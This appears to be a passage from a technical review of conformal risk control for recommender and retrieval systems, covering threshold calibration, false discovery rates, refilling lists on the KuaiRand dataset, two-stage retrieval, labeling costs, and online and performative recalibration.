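A threshold reduces errors by removing items, so a page with 20 slots may end up half empty. De Toni and colleagues give an example in which at most 10% of the items shown may be unwanted, and only an empty list meets that limit. The ranking model gives item D a score of 5 and items A, B and C a score of 1 each. The example works if D is the item the user would flag. A threshold above 5 shows nothing, a threshold between 1 and 5 shows only D, which is unwanted, and a threshold of 1 or less shows all four items, a quarter of them unwanted.

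One such user does little harm when the limit applies to an average, because better lists for other users offset it. Problems arise when the model often gives its highest scores to unwanted items. A different score could also help, because if D had scored lowest, a threshold could have kept A, B and C.

As a remedy, De Toni and colleagues refill the list with videos the user has already seen and did not flag. The recommender pools these with the new videos that pass the threshold, and a ranking model picks the top 20. The method assumes that users who did not flag a video the first time will not flag it later. This assumption nearly holds on Kuaishou, where users flagged only 0.11% of repeated videos on the second viewing but not the first. They had watched those videos for half a second on average the first time, so the method reuses a video only if the user watched more than a set share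 of it.

De Toni and colleagues tested this on KuaiRand, a public dataset of Kuaishou activity, with 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and lists of 20. Both removal and refilling cut unwanted videos by at least the intended amount, and removal often cut more. But removal sharply lowered nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a measure of ranking quality that gives more credit for relevant items near the top. Refilling lowered it less, and part of that drop may come from the experiment, which reused each video's original watch time instead of predicting interest in a second viewing.

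In these tests, any watch time above zero qualified a video for reuse. Without that condition, the lists exceeded the limit on unwanted videos. The calibration data contained only videos users had seen once, so it had no record of flags on second viewings. Calibrating on complete refilled lists should solve this, because *Learn then Test* allows any fixed rule for building a set. Requiring a longer first viewing also made the replacements safer, but fewer videos qualified and the lists became shorter again.

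### A fraction that can rise and fall

De Toni and colleagues choose their threshold by conformal risk control, a relative of *Learn then Test* that limits the expected error and has no separate δ. With n calibration users and an average error of R̂(λ), it picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

With 8,000 users and α = 0.30, the average error can be as high as 0.2999, while the Hoeffding test requires it to be below 0.288. In exchange, the error may slightly exceed α in many individual calibrations, as long as its average over all possible calibrations does not.

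The theorem behind this rule requires that the error never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, increasing the threshold from 1 to 5 raises the unwanted fraction from 25% to 100%, although they argue that removing items cannot raise the risk.

Refilling every list to the same length would fix this if the same score were used for both the threshold and the order, because a newly admitted video could then displace only a safe replacement. But in the experiment, a second model set the order, so a newly admitted good video could displace an unwanted one. The measured errors still stayed within the limits, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

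De Toni and colleagues mention a general repair, which replaces the error at each threshold with the highest error at that threshold or any stricter one. This is valid but conservative, because a user whose top-scoring item is unwanted then counts as a complete failure at every threshold that shows them anything. If 15% of users are in this position, no threshold that gives everyone a list can meet a limit below 15%, however good the other items are.

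*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the one-directional requirement with stability, meaning roughly that one more data point barely affects the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the error can exceed its target when the requirement is not met. *Learn then Test* does not have this requirement, so an operator who can accept its wider margin can use it instead.

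### Users who flag more than others

A shared threshold can suit some users better than others. De Toni and colleagues compared people who flagged fewer than one in a thousand videos, about 60% of the users they analyzed, with those who flagged more. At strict limits, unwanted content fell further for the people who rarely flagged videos. They conclude that users who flag often have an outsized influence on the threshold, which may make it too strict for everyone else.

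They suggest calibrating separately for each user who has enough data, but few users would have enough. The average user in their analysis watched 7,417 videos in a month, or about 370 lists of 20. With 370 lists and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding margin is 5.6%, while most of these users flag less than 0.1% of what they see. Even the much smaller correction in conformal risk control, 1/371 or 0.27%, is larger than that flag rate. Lists shown to the same person are also unlikely to be independent.

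The same dependence can affect a shared threshold. If the operator draws calibration queries from the logs of a small group of heavy users, 8,000 queries contain less information than 8,000 independent ones. Sampling one query per user avoids this, but the FDR is then an average over users instead of queries.

### Retrieval before ranking

In a large recommender, a fast retrieval model usually selects candidates from the full catalog before a slower model ranks them. Because the paper evaluates items only against the other candidates, its false discovery rate doesn't account for good items that retrieval missed.

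In *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025) set a limit for each stage. The retrieval loss is the share of relevant documents that the first stage misses. The ranking loss is the weighted share of sufficiently relevant documents missing from the final set, with the jth most relevant document weighted in proportion to 1/log(j + 1). Showing more documents reduces both losses because they measure missed documents, but it usually increases the FDR.

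They tried both calibration methods. Their version of *Learn then Test* applies a Bonferroni correction to the retrieval thresholds, then runs fixed sequence testing on the ranking thresholds for each retrieval threshold that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted pair of thresholds meets both limits. Their version of conformal risk control limits the expected losses, but for the ranking stage the guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the calibration sample grows. With both methods, they chose the acceptable pair that gave the smallest final set on average.

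These are the averages over ten runs with both limits at 0.1. MSLR is another collection of web searches.

| Dataset | Method | Retrieval loss | Ranking loss | Set size | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR | Learn then Test | 0.0003 | 0.077 | 70.3 | 0.746 |
| MSLR | Conformal risk control | 0.0069 | 0.098 | 67.9 | 0.750 |
| Yahoo! | Learn then Test | 0.0052 | 0.079 | 28.4 | 0.938 |
| Yahoo! | Conformal risk control | 0.0053 | 0.100 | 27.5 | 0.941 |

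Conformal risk control used nearly all of the permitted ranking loss and returned slightly smaller sets. The stronger guarantee therefore required about two more documents per query on MSLR and one more on Yahoo!. When Xu and colleagues raised the ranking limit to 0.2, conformal risk control's average loss slightly exceeded it, at 0.2006 on MSLR and 0.2014 on Yahoo!.

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant enough, so about a quarter of those returned on MSLR were not. Neither method limits the share that fall below that standard. An operator could add an FDR limit using *Learn then Test*, but there may be no thresholds that satisfy all three limits, because finding nearly every relevant document means including many doubtful ones.

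### Where the labels come from

Yahoo!'s editors graded the candidates for each query. A live service would need fresh labels every time it recalibrated, and human ratings are expensive. Clicks and flags cost almost nothing, but users provide them only for items they see. To test a looser threshold, an operator needs labels for items that the current threshold hides.

Clicks and watch time are also ambiguous. Kuaishou users who flagged a video only on the second viewing spent almost 11 seconds on average on that viewing, so a long viewing can end in a complaint. Flags are clearer but rare. De Toni and colleagues found that scoring models trained on flags needed more replacements than models that ignored them, not fewer as they had expected, probably because there were too few flags to learn from.

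Rare flags make calibration harder too. Suppose an operator wants to guarantee that at most 0.1% of items are unwanted, and the measured share is 0.05%. With δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding test would need about 4.6 million lists, while the Hoeffding–Bentkus test would need about 15,000, which is realistic for a large platform.

One way to save money on human ratings is to check only some of the candidates. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* for a system that returns the first few results of a ranking and aims to include at least one acceptable result with a chosen probability. Calibration needs only a quantile of the positions at which the first acceptable result appears. The method checks the top result for every query, then the second result for every query that still lacks an acceptable one, and so on until further checks cannot change the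 quantile.

On retrieval, mathematics and model-selection tasks, this took 15% to 82% fewer checks than working through the queries one at a time and produced identical sets. In a retrieval test with 40 calibration queries, the average number of checks fell from 261 to 174.

The guarantee is much weaker than a limit on the FDR, since a list with one acceptable result and nine poor ones satisfies it. The reduction in checks doesn't carry over directly to the FDR either, because the FDP depends on every item in the list. If the operator uses an absolute standard of quality, random sampling can reduce the number of checks in a similar way. A rater checks one random item from each list and scores it 1 if it is poor and 0 if it is good. An empty list scores 0. The expected score is exactly the FDR, and the Hoeffding margin stays the same, so testing a threshold on 8,000 queries takes at most 8,000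 checks, however long the lists are.

Language models could supply labels even more cheaply. *GenCAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to judge whether items match a user's stable preferences. Its guarantee limits the share of recommendations that the model labels as mismatched. Users may disagree with those labels, and *GenCAR* treats this disagreement as a separate source of error.

### The order of the list

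The FDP does not depend on the order of the items. A list of ten with three poor items has an FDP of 0.3 whether the poor items come first or last, though users are more likely to see them at the top. An operator could weight each position j by 1/log(j + 1) and limit the weighted share of poor items instead. In this example, that share would be 0.47 if the poor items came first and 0.20 if they came last. It always lies between 0 and 1, so the calibration procedure needs no other change. The ranking loss used by Xu and colleagues would not help, because its weights depend on the documents' relevance, not their position.

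Other recent methods express uncertainty about the ranking itself. *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a set of plausible ranks that contains its true rank with a chosen probability. These sets are up to 36% smaller than an earlier method's but can still be wide. In one test at 90% coverage, the average set spanned 58% of the ranking, compared with 73% for the earlier method.

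In *Conformal ordering*, Lee and Ren (2026) certify individual comparisons instead. For four items, the method might certify that the first belongs ahead of the other three but not certify the order of the middle two. It limits the expected share of certified comparisons that are wrong.

Neither method limits the number of poor items, so a list can be perfectly ordered even if every page on it is useless. Both also assume that the labelled and unlabelled items are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. This is plausible for a single pool of job applicants but less so for a search engine, because each query has its own candidates and usually none of them has a label yet.

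### New items and shifting tastes

The guarantee assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but new items, news events and changes in taste can all make them differ. Suppose calibration produces a threshold with an FDR of 0.29, just within a limit of 0.30. If a new kind of query then makes up 10% of traffic, and the model recommends only poor items for it, the FDR rises to 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.361, and the old calibration data would not show the increase.

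Recalibrating on recent data is the obvious response, and De Toni and colleagues recommend updating the threshold periodically. Wang and colleagues train GenCAR's ranking model to cope with changes in what a platform displays, when people use it or which items are popular, but their FDR guarantee still requires calibration data that match the new conditions. It therefore doesn't protect users until those data arrive.

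Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, instead adjust the calibration after every prediction. They assume that larger sets have lower losses, so the direction has to be reversed for the FDP. With a step size γ, the update becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma\,(\mathrm{FDP}_t - \alpha)$$

A list with too many poor items raises the threshold for the next query, and a good list lowers it. If the threshold rises above 1, the next list is empty and has an FDP of zero, so the threshold comes down again. It can therefore never exceed 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T queries gives

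$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{FDP}_t \leq \alpha + \frac{1+\gamma-\lambda_1}{\gamma T}$$

With γ = 0.05 and a starting threshold of 0.7, the average over the first 1,000 queries can exceed α by at most 0.007. This bound holds for any sequence of queries, including one the recommender has influenced. It requires labels only for the items shown, provided the standard of quality is absolute.

The operator has to learn the FDP of each list before the next update, which is unrealistic with human raters. The operator could update only on a rated sample, but the bound would then apply only to that sample. The bound also covers only the average over time, so a recommender could satisfy it by alternating between empty pages and very poor ones. Feldman and colleagues tested their method on time series and on estimating distances in road scenes, not on recommendations.

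### When recommendations change the data

A recommender influences what people watch, and what they watch becomes its future training and calibration data. Changing the threshold alone can affect their behavior. If a looser threshold shows people more poor items, some may leave or search differently, and the FDR measured under the old threshold no longer applies.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with a threshold that alters the data in this way. They start from a threshold known to be safe, which for a recommender could be one that shows nothing. In each round, they collect fresh data under the current threshold λₜ₋₁ and move to the lowest threshold λ for which

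$$\hat{R}(\lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda_{t-1} - \lambda) \leq \alpha$$

Here R̂(λ) is the average loss that λ would have on those data, and c is a statistical margin. The last term allows for the effect of changing the threshold. If τ = 1, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 adds 0.05 to the estimated risk. The process ends when further progress would be too small. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold used is safe.

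The operator has to choose a τ larger than the data's true sensitivity to the threshold. That sensitivity is usually unknown, and Li and colleagues suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field. Their proof also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, which rules out the ordinary FDP. Because their model assumes that the data depend only on the current threshold, the proof doesn't cover tastes that change for other reasons. Their experiments concern credit default, where a bank's lending rules can change how applicants behave.

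A live service also retrains its ranking model on data that earlier versions helped produce. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They estimate each candidate policy's risk by reweighting past losses, giving more weight to those from actions the candidate would likely take. The weights also account for the influence of earlier data on later policies. They then compute upper bounds on the risks that hold for all candidates at once, and select only from candidates whose bound is below α.

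The probability that risk exceeds the target α is guaranteed to be at most δ only as the amount of data approaches infinity. The operator also needs a fallback policy already known to be safe. Guo and colleagues report that the method kept risk within the target on a simple decision problem, a question-answering benchmark and a task of filtering medical claims.

The method requires the situations the system faces, such as incoming users and their requests, to keep the same distribution. It therefore allows for changes in what a recommender shows but not for the recommender's effect on what people want. The reweighting also requires policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities. A fixed threshold always shows a given item or never does, so the past data contain no feedback on the items it excluded. A recommender using this method would have to show some of those items occasionally,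 including some it predicts will be poor.
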